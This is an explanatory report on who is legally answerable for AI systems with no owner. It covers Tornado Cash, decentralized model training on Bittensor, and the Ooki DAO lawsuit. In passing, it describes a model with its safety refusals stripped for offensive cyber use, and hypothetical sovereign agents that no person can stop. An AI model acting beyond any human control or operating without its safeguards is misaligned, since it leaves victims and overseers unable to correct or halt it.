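# Who answers for an AI system that has no legal owner

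## What does it mean for an AI system to have no legal owner?

An AI system is ownerless when no identifiable legal person has both the right and the practical power to change or withdraw it. A legal person is a human being or an organization that can own property, owe duties, and sue or be sued. Most widely used AI systems have such an owner. For example, OpenAI trains its GPT models, offers them under its own name and can switch them off, so anyone harmed by one knows at least which company to contact. Someone harmed by an ownerless system has no obvious person or company to contact. The system may come from a group that exists only as a series of online votes, from someone who publishes under a pseudonym, or from makers who have since abandoned it.

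One technical reason is that many current models are open-weight, meaning their makers publish the trained parameters and anyone can download, copy and run them. These parameters are the numbers that training produces, and they determine how the model responds. A maker who later regrets the release can take down the original file, but the copies on other people's machines will keep working.

### Title, authorship, control and responsibility

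A company such as OpenAI combines four things that can be separated. Title is the legal right to use the weights or code and to keep others from using them. Authorship is having written the code or trained the model. Practical control is the ability to alter or stop the system, with or without any right to do so. Legal responsibility is the duty to pay for harm, or to obey a court order about it. The history of Tornado Cash, a piece of financial software with no AI in it, suggests that responsibility need not follow title, and that someone can still be a defendant in a case about a system that no one owns.

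Tornado Cash runs on a blockchain, a public ledger that many independent computers maintain. Its working parts are smart contracts, programs stored on the blockchain that run automatically when a user triggers them. They need not be contracts in law. Some person or group can change a mutable smart contract, but once it is made immutable, nobody can alter or remove it. According to *Van Loon v. TREA* (2024), a ruling by the US Court of Appeals for the Fifth Circuit, a group of developers that included Roman Storm, Roman Semenov and Alexey Pertsev put the software online in 2019. Its main contracts pool and shuffle users' cryptocurrency so that observers cannot match deposits to withdrawals. At first the developers could update these pools. In 2020 they gave up that power in a public ceremony with more than 1,100 participants, and at least twenty contracts became immutable.

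The developers then announced a decentralized autonomous organization (DAO), a group that makes decisions by voting on a blockchain, often without any registered legal form. They also created a governance token called TORN, a tradable digital unit that gives its holder a vote in the DAO. TORN holders can approve new projects and change some optional features, but they cannot change the pools, and most have never registered to vote.

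In 2022 the US Treasury sanctioned Tornado Cash, which North Korean hackers had used to launder stolen money. Six users sued, and the Fifth Circuit ruled for them. It reasoned that the sanctions statute covers only "property", and that Tornado Cash's immutable smart contracts are "not capable of being owned" because nobody can exclude anyone else from using them. The contracts have known developers, but nobody owns or controls them. The United States still charged two of the developers, Storm and Semenov, with money laundering, and Dutch authorities arrested a third, Pertsev, on similar charges. These charges don't prove guilt, and a criminal case is not a claim for compensation, but the charges were based on the developers' own alleged conduct, so prosecutors didn't need to identify an owner.

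The ruling is narrow. It interprets one word in a sanctions statute, leaves open whether Tornado Cash is an "entity" under that statute, and accepts that mutable contracts are in some sense ownable. Open-weight models also differ from the pools. Although nobody controls all the copies of a model, each copy sits on a particular machine, and whoever runs that machine can delete the copy, retrain it or lock other people out.

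### Four kinds of ownerless system

Some systems depend on many people who collectively contribute money, computers or votes, with no registered organization in charge. One AI example is Covenant-72B, a language model that independent participants trained over the internet in exchange for tokens, though how far it lacks a controller needs a closer look.

Anonymous release is more common and easier to document. In early October 2026, Hugging Face, a site where developers share models, took down a model that a user called Audnai had advertised as "abliterated for offensive cyber", meaning that its safety refusals had been removed and it was intended for attacking computers. In *Hugging Face appears to be hosting a load of models*, Stokel-Walker (2026) found that several other models by Audnai were still online a month later. Only Audnai is anonymous in this case. Audnai had modified GLM-5.3,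 whose developer, Z.ai, is a known company, as is Hugging Face.

Ox Alpha appeared in August 2026 on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests on to other firms' models. According to OpenRouter's listing, *Ox Alpha*, the model came from a third-party provider that chose to stay anonymous during a preview, and OpenRouter neither developed nor owned it. Constantin (2026), in *A free AI model is winning over developers*, reported that the provider kept users' prompts and had, by one account, capacity for 100 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. Guesses at its identity ranged from Z.ai to Microsoft. Nobody runs computers on that scale without knowing who pays for them, so Ox Alpha almost certainly had an owner in the ordinary sense. The public didn't know the owner's name, but that is a much smaller problem than having no one in control, because a name can come out later.

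A maker may also abandon a system by going out of business, losing interest or deliberately renouncing control, as the Tornado Cash developers did with their pools. Fagan (2026), in *Autonomous AI and Ownership Rules*, distinguishes systems that become ownerless by accident from those made to appear ownerless on purpose. In one hypothetical case, an automated newsletter keeps gathering articles, mailing subscribers and taking payment after the record of its ownership has disappeared. In another, somebody obscures the ownership of a tax-filing program so that its income escapes tax, which lets it undercut competitors who pay. Fagan proposes a remedy from property law, under which the abandoned system would go to whoever first takes custody of it, with a bounty if custody is worth too little to attract anyone. The new custodian could repair or stop the system. Whether they would be liable for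 earlier harm is a separate question.

Self-running systems need nobody to keep them going. The Tornado Cash pools are also self-running, since they execute without human intervention and users pay the network's fee for their own transactions, so an owner has no running costs to cover. The corresponding idea in AI is the sovereign agent, an AI agent that holds its own funds and keys on infrastructure designed so that no person, including its deployer, can take them or stop the agent. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical system of this general type that earns its own server costs, outlives its owner by years and then harms someone.

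### How the law arrives at a defendant

An AI system cannot be a defendant, so a claimant has to find a person to sue. *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* (2025) compares the system to a dog, which can injure people but is legally an object. The Law Commission's *AI and the Law* (2025), a discussion paper from the body that reviews the law of England and Wales, warns of "liability gaps", cases in which no person is liable for what an AI system did. It also points out that sometimes nobody is liable for a harm even when only humans are involved, so a gap is not necessarily a defect in the law.

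Ownership usually plays a small part in deciding who is liable for harm. Where no contract covers the harm, the main route to liability is negligence. A person is liable in negligence if they owed the victim a duty of care, took less care than the law required, and so caused harm that they could reasonably have foreseen. These conditions concern what the defendant did or failed to do, and the defendant's relationship to the victim.

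Negligence law does not require the makers of an AI system to have foreseen exactly how it would cause harm, and even a very small risk can count as foreseeable. The Law Commission gives the example of a household robot that injures an infant while cleaning, for reasons nobody can reconstruct, although its makers had tested it thoroughly and it had never hurt anyone. The makers could argue that they had no way to foresee this, but a robot that moves around the same rooms as an infant might hurt the infant somehow. Their better defense is that they took every reasonable precaution and so breached no duty. If that defense succeeds, the family may have no one to claim from, even though everybody knows who made the robot and who owns it.

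English lawyers have examined more closely who is likely to be negligent. In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led group, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement drafted by Lavy, Munden and colleagues. It does not bind any court. Whittaker, a member of the expert group that the drafters consulted, summarizes the statement in *Who is liable if AI goes wrong?* In that summary, a careless user of AI is likely to be liable for foreseeable harm, and so is the developer of a narrowly targeted application. The developer of a general-purpose model is in most circumstances unlikely to be liable for uses that it could not foresee or that others had not tested enough. But Pinsent Masons' *AI developer liability for harms linked to autonomy of their systems* reports that the statement treats developers as more exposed the more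 their systems can do without human input, so a system's autonomy is not a dependable defense for its developer.

Product liability makes the producer of a defective product pay for the harm that the defect causes, without proof of carelessness. The Law Commission explains that, under the rules European countries adopted from the 1980s, a claimant who cannot practically sue the producer may be able to claim against the importer or, in some cases, the supplier. This rule is attractive for a model with no known maker, but Whittaker notes that the British statute currently covers tangible goods and probably not pure software. American claimants may also have to prove negligence. In Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI*, the law professor Ryan Calo expects US courts to avoid strict liability for AI makers if they regard AI as socially useful.

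Control matters to both kinds of claim, and different people hold different parts of it. The Law Commission gives the example of a hospital that uses a diagnostic system. The hospital can stop using the system at any time but had little say in its design. The firm that prepared the training data has no contact with patients but may have contributed to the system's errors. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) lists model developers, application builders, deployers and users among those who share responsibility, and adds that claimants may struggle to trace a harm to any particular design choice.

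When an AI system has no owner, there are usually others who may have to answer for it, but they may bear more of the loss. Companies in a supply chain normally pass losses back to one another through warranties and indemnities, as Pinsent Masons' *Liabilities arising from use of AI explored by UK experts* describes. A company that builds on an ownerless model has no such agreement with anyone upstream, so it may have to bear the whole sum if it loses in court.

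Besides awarding money, a court can issue an injunction, which orders a named person to do something or to stop, and whoever disobeys risks a fine or prison. An injunction works only if the person can comply. Ordering the Tornado Cash developers to shut the pools would achieve nothing, since they no longer have the means. Maritime law offers a partial way around this. When a ship's owner is out of reach, a claimant can have the ship arrested, and the court can sell it to pay the claim. Leibo and colleagues suggest that courts could similarly seize an ownerless AI agent's funds or "arrest" its software. The funds seem the more promising target because a popular open-weight model, unlike a ship, may be in thousands of places at once.

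### Who compensates, who withdraws, who repairs

A person harmed by an AI system wants compensation. Other users need someone to withdraw the system, or to repair it and get the repair to everyone who runs it. When an ordinary company owns the system, that one defendant can do all of this. Without an owner, the tasks may fall to different people, and some to nobody. For example, a wealthy investor may be able to pay compensation but have no access to the code, and the person who knows how to fix the model may be a volunteer programmer with no money.

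A fictional case illustrates the differences. A DAO that has never registered as a company releases an open-weight model. The model gives a patient wrong advice about the dose of a medicine, and the patient follows it and suffers an injury that causes a loss of $1,000,000. The DAO's treasury holds $200,000. Forty token holders voted for the release, and the patient's lawyers can identify three of them.

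In version A, the patient used a paid app that a company had built on the model. The company chose the model and sold the advice, so the patient has a contract with a named business and a plausible negligence claim against it. The company can shut down the app or correct the model's answers inside it, but it can't control the copies of the model that other people run.

In version B, the patient used the model directly, through a network of volunteers who run it on their own computers. Nobody sold the patient anything. Each volunteer can disconnect one machine, but the rest of the network keeps running. Because the loss results from a bodily injury, the patient does not have to prove the special relationship that, according to Pinsent Masons, English law requires for liability for purely financial harm. The patient must still show that a particular person owed a duty of care, and the people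 the patient could pursue are three voters, any volunteers the lawyers can trace, and the model's programmers if they signed their work. The treasury, if a court can reach it, would cover a fifth of the loss.

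## How is a model trained and run without a company, and who still controls it?

Decentralized training means training one model on computers that belong to many independent parties and communicate over the internet. A company normally trains a large model in a data center, where fast cables let thousands of processors share their results after every step. Home internet connections are far too slow for that. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that training DeepSeek-V3, a model with 671 billion parameters, over home connections would take about 5,000 years if the computers shared their results after every step. Decentralized training became practical when researchers found ways for the computers to exchange much less data, much less often.

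### How participants train one model together

The best-documented case is Covenant-72B, a model that the developer Covenant AI released in March 2026. Covenant AI organized the training on Bittensor, a blockchain network that pays people in tokens for contributing to AI projects. *Covenant-72B* (Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues, 2026) describes how the participants, known on Bittensor as miners, train the model in rounds. Each miner starts a round with an identical copy of the whole model, downloads an assigned portion of the training text, and trains the copy on it for 30 steps, which takes 20 minutes, without contacting anyone else. The miner's software then subtracts the new parameters from the old ones, which gives a list of 72 billion changes.

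The full list would occupy about 288 gigabytes, so the software compresses it. It divides the list into blocks of 4,096 numbers, keeps the 64 largest changes in each block and rounds each of them to 2 bits. Another 12 bits record each change's position in the block. At 32 bits per number, this shrinks a block from 131,072 bits to 896, a factor of about 146. The software also stores what it left out and adds most of it to the next round's changes, so a small change that keeps recurring is eventually included.

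In symbols, let θ be the shared model, θᵣ miner r's copy after the 30 steps, and eᵣ the leftovers from earlier rounds. Miner r sends

Δᵣ = Q(Top(0.95 eᵣ + θ − θᵣ)),

where Top keeps the largest changes in each block and Q rounds them. Everyone then replaces θ with θ − α × (the average of the Δᵣ). The multiplier α was 1 for most of the run.

Before this averaging, a participant called a validator checks the miners' changes and decides which ones go into the model. The miners upload their compressed changes to online storage at Cloudflare, an American internet company, and the validator's software tests some of them on small samples of text. A useful change lowers the model's loss, which measures how badly it predicts the next word fragment. The change should also help more on the miner's assigned training text than on other text. If it does not, the miner may have copied someone else's work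 and gets a negative score. The validator picks at most 20 changes per round, and every miner downloads and applies the same ones, so all copies of the model are identical again. *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs* (2025) introduced this scoring system, called Gauntlet, which also determines how many tokens each miner earns.

### Who trained Covenant-72B

Covenant-72B has 72 billion parameters and was trained on about 1.1 trillion tokens of text. At least 70 different miners contributed over the whole run, with an average of 16.9 in each round. Exchanging and merging their changes to the model took about 70 seconds per round, so the machines spent about 94.5% of their time computing.

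Covenant-72B scored 67.1% on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Llama 2 70B, which Meta trained in data centers on nearly twice as much text, scored 65.6%, and K2, a 65-billion-parameter model from the open-source project LLM360, scored 65.5%. On HellaSwag, a test of everyday inference, Covenant-72B scored 80.6%, below Llama 2's 84.3% and K2's 82.9%. These results are respectable for a new method, but Llama 2 dates from 2023.

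Anyone could join the run without permission, provided they had at least eight Nvidia B200 processors, which are data-center hardware. Cruz, in *Orion-100B*, puts the rental price at about $50 an hour and concludes that "almost no one can join". At that price, a miner who stayed for a month would have paid about $36,000. *Bittensor's SN3 Bets the Network on a Trillion-Parameter Training Run* (2026), a blog post by the blockchain services seller BlockEden.xyz, describes "anonymous miners on home internet connections" training the model, which seems unlikely given the hardware required. The miners were more likely businesses or well-funded specialists who expected to earn more in tokens than they spent on computers.

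The blockchain identifies a miner only by a number, which can pass from one owner to another, so the count of 70 miners is a minimum. But a miner who rented servers may be traceable through the cloud company, which would normally have billing records. Participants in earlier projects were easier still to trace because they had to be approved. For example, Prime Intellect published a list of partners, including Hugging Face and Arcee, that contributed computing power to INTELLECT-1, a 10-billion-parameter model.

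The miners also had little say in how Covenant-72B was built. Lidin and eight co-authors, all named in the paper, come from Covenant AI and Mila, a research institute in Montreal. The developers chose the model's design, prepared the training text and hosted it for the miners to download. They extended the training schedule when fewer miners than expected joined, and lowered α to 0.65 when progress stalled. They then made the chat version outside the network.

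Covenant AI controlled Covenant-72B during training, but gave up that control by publishing the parameters under the Apache License, which lets anyone use and modify them. Running a finished model is also far easier than training it. Covenant-72B's parameters take up 144 gigabytes at the usual 16 bits each, so one well-equipped server can hold them and run the model without miners, a validator or a blockchain.

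A different method could let people with much less money take part. In Orion-100B, a test run by the developer Macrocosmos, each machine held only a slice of a 100-billion-parameter model and passed its results to the machine with the next slice. Each machine needed one processor, which cost $1.25 an hour. No participant in such a network has the complete model, so none could test alone whether it gives dangerous advice. So far this is only a demonstration. Macrocosmos used 48 processors in five American data centers, had not yet opened the run to untrusted participants, and stopped after two days and 1.1 billion tokens, a thousandth of what Covenant-72B was trained on.

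### Teutonic-I and its 203 winners

Bittensor consists of subnets, separate projects that each have their own task, token and owner. Covenant-72B came from Subnet 3. After Covenant AI left in April 2026, the subnet took the name Teutonic and began training models through a contest, without merging changes. A miner downloads the current best model, the "king", tries to improve it by any method and submits the result as a challenger. Validators test both models on the same passages of text. If the challenger's loss is lower by more than a set margin, at 99.9% confidence, it becomes the new king and everyone then works from it.

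The contest for Teutonic-I ran from June 2 to August 10, 2026. According to the model card, Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B*, the challenger won 203 of 2,163 duels. The organizers published the 191st winner. It has 8.6 billion parameters, despite the "10B" in its name, and scored 75.3% on MMLU, well above Covenant-72B, which is eight times its size.

Covenant AI knew what text its miners had trained on because it had supplied it, but Teutonic's miners chose their own. The duels measured only loss, so validators couldn't have told whether a miner had lowered it with medical textbooks, pirated novels or another company's chatbot output. The card omits the names, licenses and filtering of even the twelve datasets that the organizers drew on for the contest. It also doesn't state whether anyone checked the training data for test questions, whose presence would inflate the scores. It documents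 no safety training and warns against relying on the model alone for medical decisions.

A dosing error like the one in the fictional DAO case would be hard to trace in a model built this way. The faulty text might have entered through any of the 191 winning versions, and perhaps only the miner who used it knew about it.

Still, the model card asks people to cite four authors: Jacob Steeves, Krzysztof Warchoł, Hubert Korzeniewski and Antoni Bombała. The account that uploaded the model to Hugging Face is called "dendriteholdings", which sounds like a company, although a username doesn't prove that one exists. A claimant would start with these names, especially Steeves, because he also co-founded Bittensor.

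### The break between Covenant AI and Bittensor

On April 9, 2026, Sam Dare announced that Covenant AI, which he founded, was leaving Bittensor. The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026) reports that Dare wrote that Bittensor's central promise, that no single entity controls it, "is a lie". Bittensor says that three keyholders, called the Triumvirate, are jointly responsible for its upgrades. Dare alleged that Steeves effectively controlled all three and changed the network whenever he liked. He also accused Steeves of cutting off token payments to Covenant AI's three subnets, taking away its power to moderate its own discussion channels, shutting down its infrastructure, and selling tokens to pressure it.

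Steeves replied the next day. In The Block's *Bittensor co-founder denies suspending subnet emissions after Covenant AI exit* (2026), he said that he could not suspend payments and had no privileges beyond those of other token holders. He said he had sold some of the three subnets' tokens because the subnets were not running, and that the sales came to less than 1% of what he had invested in Dare's teams. He admitted temporarily stopping Dare from deleting posts that Steeves called honest criticism. He did not respond to the claim that he controlled the Triumvirate.

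Both men had an interest in their version, and they knew each other well, having co-written the paper that introduced Gauntlet. Morris's *Conviction* also notes that in 2024 Dare was an engineering manager at the Opentensor Foundation, the organization behind Bittensor. The network's documentation is better evidence. Bittensor's *Governance* states that upgrades and other privileged operations go through three keys belonging to the foundation, and that "there is no on-chain voting today". Dare was therefore right that a few keyholders run the network. The documentation doesn't show that they took orders from Steeves, who had stepped down as the foundation's chief executive, according to TAO Daily's *Recap of Bittensor's Novelty Search*.

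BlockEden.xyz reports that community miners restarted all three abandoned subnets from open-source code "without a central operator". That is misleading for Subnet 3, at least. *Teutonic Is Live. Const Is Cooking*, a report from the Bittensor news site TAO Daily, credits Steeves, who goes by "Const" online, with rebuilding it in four days. Steeves told users that he had also written the original version of Covenant AI's reward mechanism. He is the first listed author of Teutonic-I, which fits this account.

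Steeves could restart the training, but Dare still had the key that made him Subnet 3's legal-sounding "owner". Steeves warned people not to buy the subnet's token because Dare might be able to drain the money. But TAO Daily's *Is Subnet 3 a Buy Right Now?* reports that Steeves said his side had enough stake (tokens committed to the network) to move the ownership keys to other developers. A court that wanted to stop the training and keep the funds in place might have needed to address both men.

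Since July, Bittensor has let people take over a subnet more than a year old by locking up enough of its tokens for long enough, according to Arbos (2026) in *The V431 Upgrade*. However, Bittensor's *Conviction Normalization* points out that the current owner's tokens count immediately while a challenger's take about 43 days to mature, so an attentive owner can always stay ahead. A voting system still in development would let up to 32 leading subnet owners and validators block changes that the Triumvirate has approved, according to Learn Bittensor's *Governance Plan*, updated on August 3, 2026. The foundation also intends to dissolve, according to TAO Daily's *Const Unveils Bittensor's Most Aggressive Governance Roadmap Yet*. That would remove an organization that a court could contact, but somebody would presumably still hold the keys.

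None of these powers extends to the copies of Covenant-72B that other people already hold.

### Who knows what, and who can stop what

*SoK* (Lui, Sun and colleagues, 2024), a survey of AI projects that use blockchains, counts a project as decentralized if it meets even some of the survey's criteria for data, computing, ownership, rewards and governance. The label is therefore little help in working out who makes the decisions. It is more useful to ask what each participant knows and can do. The table is based on an open-weight model from a network like Bittensor. One person may fill several roles, as Steeves did.

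| Role | What they know | What they can change | What they can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Initiator, who starts and directs the project | The model's purpose and design, and the training data if they supplied it | The design, data and rules before release; a new version afterwards | The training run, while they hold the necessary keys or accounts |
| Code author | How the training software works and where it is weak | The published code, though others can keep using the old version | Nothing, in this role alone |
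| Miner | Their own data, methods and hardware | Their own contribution | Their own machine |
| Validator | Which miners, by number, contributed and how they scored | Which contributions enter the model | The run, if nobody replaces them |
| Token holder | The public record, and often little about the model | Whatever the rules put to a vote; on Bittensor, sometimes who owns a subnet | Usually nothing alone |
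| Uploader | Which files they published and what they left undocumented | The model's page, its warnings and the version on offer | Downloads from that page |
| Host, who stores the model or runs it for others | Account details and often traffic | The terms of access | Storage or service on their own machines |
| App builder | What the app is for, who uses it and what they complain about | Instructions, filters and the choice of model | Their own app |

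Knowledge of a model and power over it often belong to different people. In the fictional DAO case, the three token holders whom the lawyers can identify may know nothing about the medical text behind the wrong dose. The miner who chose that text may be known only by a number on a blockchain. An initiator or a validator had more influence over the model than the token holders or the miner, and on Bittensor the initiators have been easy to name. Negligence law governs how far such influence makes someone liable.

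### How large such models could become

In December 2025, Epoch AI found that the largest decentralized runs had used about a thousandth as much computation as leading models such as xAI's Grok 4. By the usual estimate of six arithmetic operations per parameter per token, Covenant-72B took about 5 × 10²³ operations. This is within the range Epoch AI gave for the earlier runs, so Covenant-72B did little to narrow the gap.

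Decentralized training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, compared with 5-fold for leading models. If both rates held, decentralized projects would catch up in about five and a half years. Epoch AI doubts this will happen, mainly because the projects may not be able to gather enough computers. Its comparisons with Folding@home, where volunteers lent their computers to simulate proteins, and with the machines that maintain Bitcoin suggest that decentralized networks could grow by between 30 and 3,000 times. The upper end would be enough to train a model on the scale of the leading ones of 2025, but Epoch AI still doesn't expect decentralized projects to catch up this decade.

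Splitting training across many groups of computers is also less efficient. Going from one group to eight wastes about a third of the computation, and Epoch AI roughly extrapolates that with 10,000 groups, training would need six times as much computation for the same result. A company that can afford a data center has little reason to train this way.

Subnet 3's record supports some caution. In April 2026 Steeves said it would train a model with a trillion parameters, but the model it released in August had 8.6 billion. greyAll's *Teutonic-II 110B Genesis* describes the subnet's next model, which is to have 110 billion, but that release is still untrained and contains random numbers for miners to start from.

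### Whether strong ownerless models will come from companies

If networks can't match companies at training from scratch, the easiest way to get a strong ownerless model is to modify one that a company has published. Audnai, the anonymous Hugging Face user, did this with Z.ai's GLM-5.3.

The scores suggest why. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU, the chat version of Covenant-72B got 40.9%. Qwen3.5-9B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba with an eighth as many parameters, got 73.2%, according to CortexLM's *Teutonic 1 Chat Preview*. The two tests used different setups, and CortexLM let Qwen reason at length before answering, so the exact difference means little. But the difference is large, and Qwen3.5-9B is small for a company model. Companies' best open-weight models are further ahead.

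Some decentralized projects have also chosen to build on a company's model. Nous Research trained a 40-billion-parameter model called Consilience from scratch over its Psyche network. A version tested by Lidin and colleagues scored 24.2% on MMLU, about what guessing would score. In *The Next Phase of Psyche*, Nous says it is moving "from provability to performance" and will use the network to train its Hermes 4 model on top of a 36-billion-parameter model from ByteDance, TikTok's parent company. Nous says that smart contracts coordinate these runs with "no human intermediary", but Nous evidently chose the model. In INTELLECT-2, which Epoch AI calls the largest decentralized run of its kind, more than 800 computers helped improve Alibaba's QwQ-32B. On Bittensor, the miners of feval-center's *Bittensor Subnet 47* refine another Alibaba model, Qwen3-4B.

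Teutonic-I is the best counterexample, since it beat Covenant-72B with far fewer parameters and came out of an open contest. But it is unclear whether it is independent of company models. CortexLM, which publishes a chat model under the Teutonic name, says that the model continues the "architecture lineage" of Qwen3.5 and asks users to respect Alibaba's terms. A model can share another's architecture, or design, without copying its trained parameters. Teutonic-II also uses a company model's design, that of MiMo-V2, but its parameters start as random numbers. For Teutonic-I, the contest kept no record that would show whether any miner copied more than a design.

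For the next few years, most of the strongest ownerless systems will probably be modified company models. Networks will also train models from scratch, and these may be good enough to cause harm, since even a weaker model can give a patient the wrong dose. A victim of a modified model can at least name the company that trained the original, but that company may reply that the fault lay in a modification made by someone it doesn't know.

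## How do you sue a group with no legal form, or people whose names are unknown?

A lawsuit against an unregistered group or an anonymous person goes through the same stages as any other lawsuit, and it can fail at any of them. First, the law must allow this kind of defendant to be sued (capacity). The claimant must then deliver the court papers (service), and the court must have authority over the defendant (personal jurisdiction). A defendant who ignores the papers can lose without a trial (default judgment). Finally, the claimant must get someone to pay or obey the judgment (enforcement).

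A DAO went through most of these stages in *CFTC v. Ooki DAO* between 2022 and 2023. The Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), which regulates US derivatives markets, sued over cryptocurrency trading software. The case did not involve AI, but like the group behind a token network's model, the defendant had a name, a website, a treasury and a changing set of token holders.

### From company to DAO

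The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Concluding That Service Has Been Achieved* (2022) summarizes the CFTC's allegations. Tom Bean and Kyle Kistner founded bZeroX, LLC. From June 2019, its software, which ran on the Ethereum blockchain, let anyone with a cryptocurrency wallet bet on the prices of digital assets, partly with borrowed money. The company held "Administrator Keys" that allowed it to change the code, pause trading and direct users' funds. It had not registered with the CFTC or checked its customers' identities, as the law requires of most such exchanges.

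In August 2021 the founders handed the keys to a DAO, which later took the name Ooki DAO. According to the CFTC, the founders believed the transfer would put the software beyond the reach of regulators. The software kept running as before, and users' fees went into the DAO's treasury. Token holders decided how to use the keys. They usually discussed a proposal on the DAO's online forum, held a non-binding "snapshot" vote, and then held a binding one on the blockchain. Through these votes they renamed the DAO and agreed to compensate users who had lost money in thefts.

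On September 22, 2022, the CFTC announced a settlement with bZeroX and its founders and sued the DAO. The law firm Skadden (2022) reported that CFTC commissioner Summer Mersinger dissented from the settlement because of how it treated the DAO's members.

### Whether a DAO can be a defendant

Under Rule 17(b) of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, state law decides whether a group that is not a corporation can be sued in federal court. But if the claim is based on the US Constitution or a federal statute, a partnership or unincorporated association can be sued in its common name even if state law would not allow it.

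California allows lawsuits against groups with no legal form. Section 18035(a) of its Corporations Code defines an unincorporated association as an unincorporated group of two or more people joined "by mutual consent" for a shared lawful purpose, whether or not they seek a profit. California courts also consider whether the group uses a common name and whether fairness requires them to recognize it, as it can when people who dealt with the group say that it violated their rights.

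The DAO never appeared in court, but four organizations argued that the CFTC could not sue it this way. They were LeXpunK, a community of lawyers and software developers; the DeFi Education Fund, an advocacy group; and two investment firms, Paradigm and Andreessen Horowitz. They took part as amici curiae, outsiders whom a court allows to submit arguments. Judge William Orrick treated their briefs as requests to reconsider his earlier decision on service.

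The amici argued that Ooki DAO was a technology, so suing it was like suing the internet. Orrick replied that the CFTC could have sued bZeroX for the way it used the keys, and that the token holders had taken over those keys. The CFTC was suing the people who now controlled the software, under the name they shared.

They also argued that people who cast different votes at different times had not joined "by mutual consent". Orrick thought it enough that they had joined willingly, whether or not they agreed on any particular proposal. Anyone who did not want a say could have sold their tokens. He added that even holders who never voted seemed to belong to the DAO, because nobody had suggested any reason to hold a token except to vote. This goes further than the CFTC's settlement with the founders, which described the DAO as the holders who vote their tokens. It is also the least convincing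 part of Orrick's reasoning, because many people buy governance tokens hoping the price will rise, and most holders of Tornado Cash's TORN token have never registered to vote.

Andreessen Horowitz argued that the DAO lacked a "lawful" purpose, citing decisions that street gangs are not unincorporated associations. Orrick answered that the DAO existed to govern a trading platform, and that platforms of this kind are legal if they follow the regulations. He also noted that the federal definition of an unincorporated association doesn't require a lawful purpose. California's does, so if a group existed only to distribute a model for fraud, a victim suing under California law might be unable to sue it in its own name.

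On fairness, Orrick wrote that "someone must be responsible" for software that was operating without registration.

His reasoning would fit Bittensor less well, since its token holders don't vote on upgrades and many hold tokens to earn more of them. A claimant would have more success suing the foundation that holds the upgrade keys, as long as it exists.

### How to serve a group that has no address

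The CFTC could not find an address for Ooki DAO or anyone authorized to accept papers for it, so it submitted the documents through the help chat box on the DAO's website and posted them on the DAO's forum. Someone soon posted there acknowledging the lawsuit and discussing what to do next. In October 2022, Judge Orrick approved this method and held that service had taken effect on September 22, according to The Block's *Judge allows CFTC to serve Ooki DAO members through help chat box* (2022).

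The amici objected that the CFTC had not followed California's rules. The federal rules let a claimant hand the papers to an association's officer or agent, but Ooki DAO had no officers. They also allow any method that state law permits. California lets a judge order delivery to one or more members, with a copy mailed to the association's last known address, but Ooki DAO had no address either. Orrick therefore relied on section 413.30 of California's Code of Civil Procedure, which lets a court choose any method "reasonably calculated to give actual notice" when no other provision fits.

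The US District Court for the Northern District of California relied on *Rio Properties*, a 2002 appeal ruling that allowed service by email on an online business that had listed email as its preferred contact method. Ooki DAO had likewise chosen to deal with the public through its chat box and forum. There was also good evidence that the message had arrived. The DAO's members discussed the case on the forum, its Twitter account mentioned it, and token holders held a snapshot vote on how to respond.

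The CFTC first disclosed at a hearing on December 7 that Bean and Kistner still held tokens. Orrick ordered the CFTC to serve them too. Willkie's *CFTC Brings First-of-Its-Kind Lawsuit Against a Decentralized Autonomous Organization* (2023) dates that order to December 13. Their lawyer said he could accept the papers for them only as individuals, and that they could no longer vote with their tokens. Orrick was satisfied, but he now dated service from December 20, three months later than the date in his first order.

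The amici had also wanted the CFTC to sue the token holders as unnamed individuals and use the court's powers to identify them. Orrick saw no need for this. The CFTC had chosen to sue the group, and nobody had alleged that individual holders could control the treasury.

Other claimants can't count on the same treatment. A doctor suing a website's alleged publisher for defamation asked the same court for permission to serve the papers by email and social media. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Denying Plaintiff's Motion for Order Authorizing Alternative Service of Process* (2025) refused, but left the doctor free to try again.

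### What the default judgment decided

The DAO missed its January 2023 deadline to respond, and the CFTC asked for a default judgment, according to the law firm Proskauer. Even when nobody objects, a court must check that it has jurisdiction before granting one. The US Constitution requires the defendant to have "minimum contacts" with the place where the court sits. The Commodity Exchange Act, under which the CFTC sued, allows service anywhere in the country, so contacts with any part of the United States counted.

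The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Motion for Default Judgment* (2023) found that the DAO had more than enough contacts with the United States. Token holders had voted while in the country, and the DAO had offered its software to American users. Kistner had acted for the DAO, and Bean had advertised it on Twitter, both from the United States. The order thus treated the members' actions, including their votes, as the group's own.

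A private claimant usually has to show that the defendant has contacts with a particular state, and a court can void a judgment entered without them. In 2025 FBI director Kash Patel won a $250,000 default judgment in Nevada against a California blogger who had called him a "Kremlin asset". JURIST's *Federal judge dismisses FBI Director Kash Patel's defamation suit against blogger* (2026) reports that a judge later declared the judgment void because the Nevada court had no jurisdiction over the blogger.

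Before entering judgment against Ooki DAO, Orrick weighed seven factors, including the strength of the claims, the sum at stake and whether the DAO had a good excuse for not appearing. He concluded that its absence was a "strategic decision". He also noted that Bean and Kistner had admitted in their settlement that the trading platform had operated unlawfully.

A default judgment binds the defendant as a judgment after a trial would, but the facts behind it may be untested. Orrick assumed that the CFTC's properly stated allegations were true. The CFTC had drafted "Findings of Fact" for him to sign, but he declined to adopt them as findings. The legal question of whether a DAO can be an association received more scrutiny, because the amici argued against it at length. Still, Orrick answered it on assumed facts, and a trial judge's ruling does not bind other courts. Proskauer cautions that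 the case may have less influence because nobody defended it.

Orrick ordered the DAO to stop violating the act and to pay $643,542, the maximum of $214,514 for each of three violations. He also granted the CFTC's request to have the DAO's website removed. The amici opposed this because a default judgment cannot give a claimant a different kind of remedy from those in the complaint. A defendant may have decided not to appear based on what the complaint demanded. Orrick replied that the complaint had described the website as the public's way to access the software, and that removing it might be the only way to give the ban any effect.

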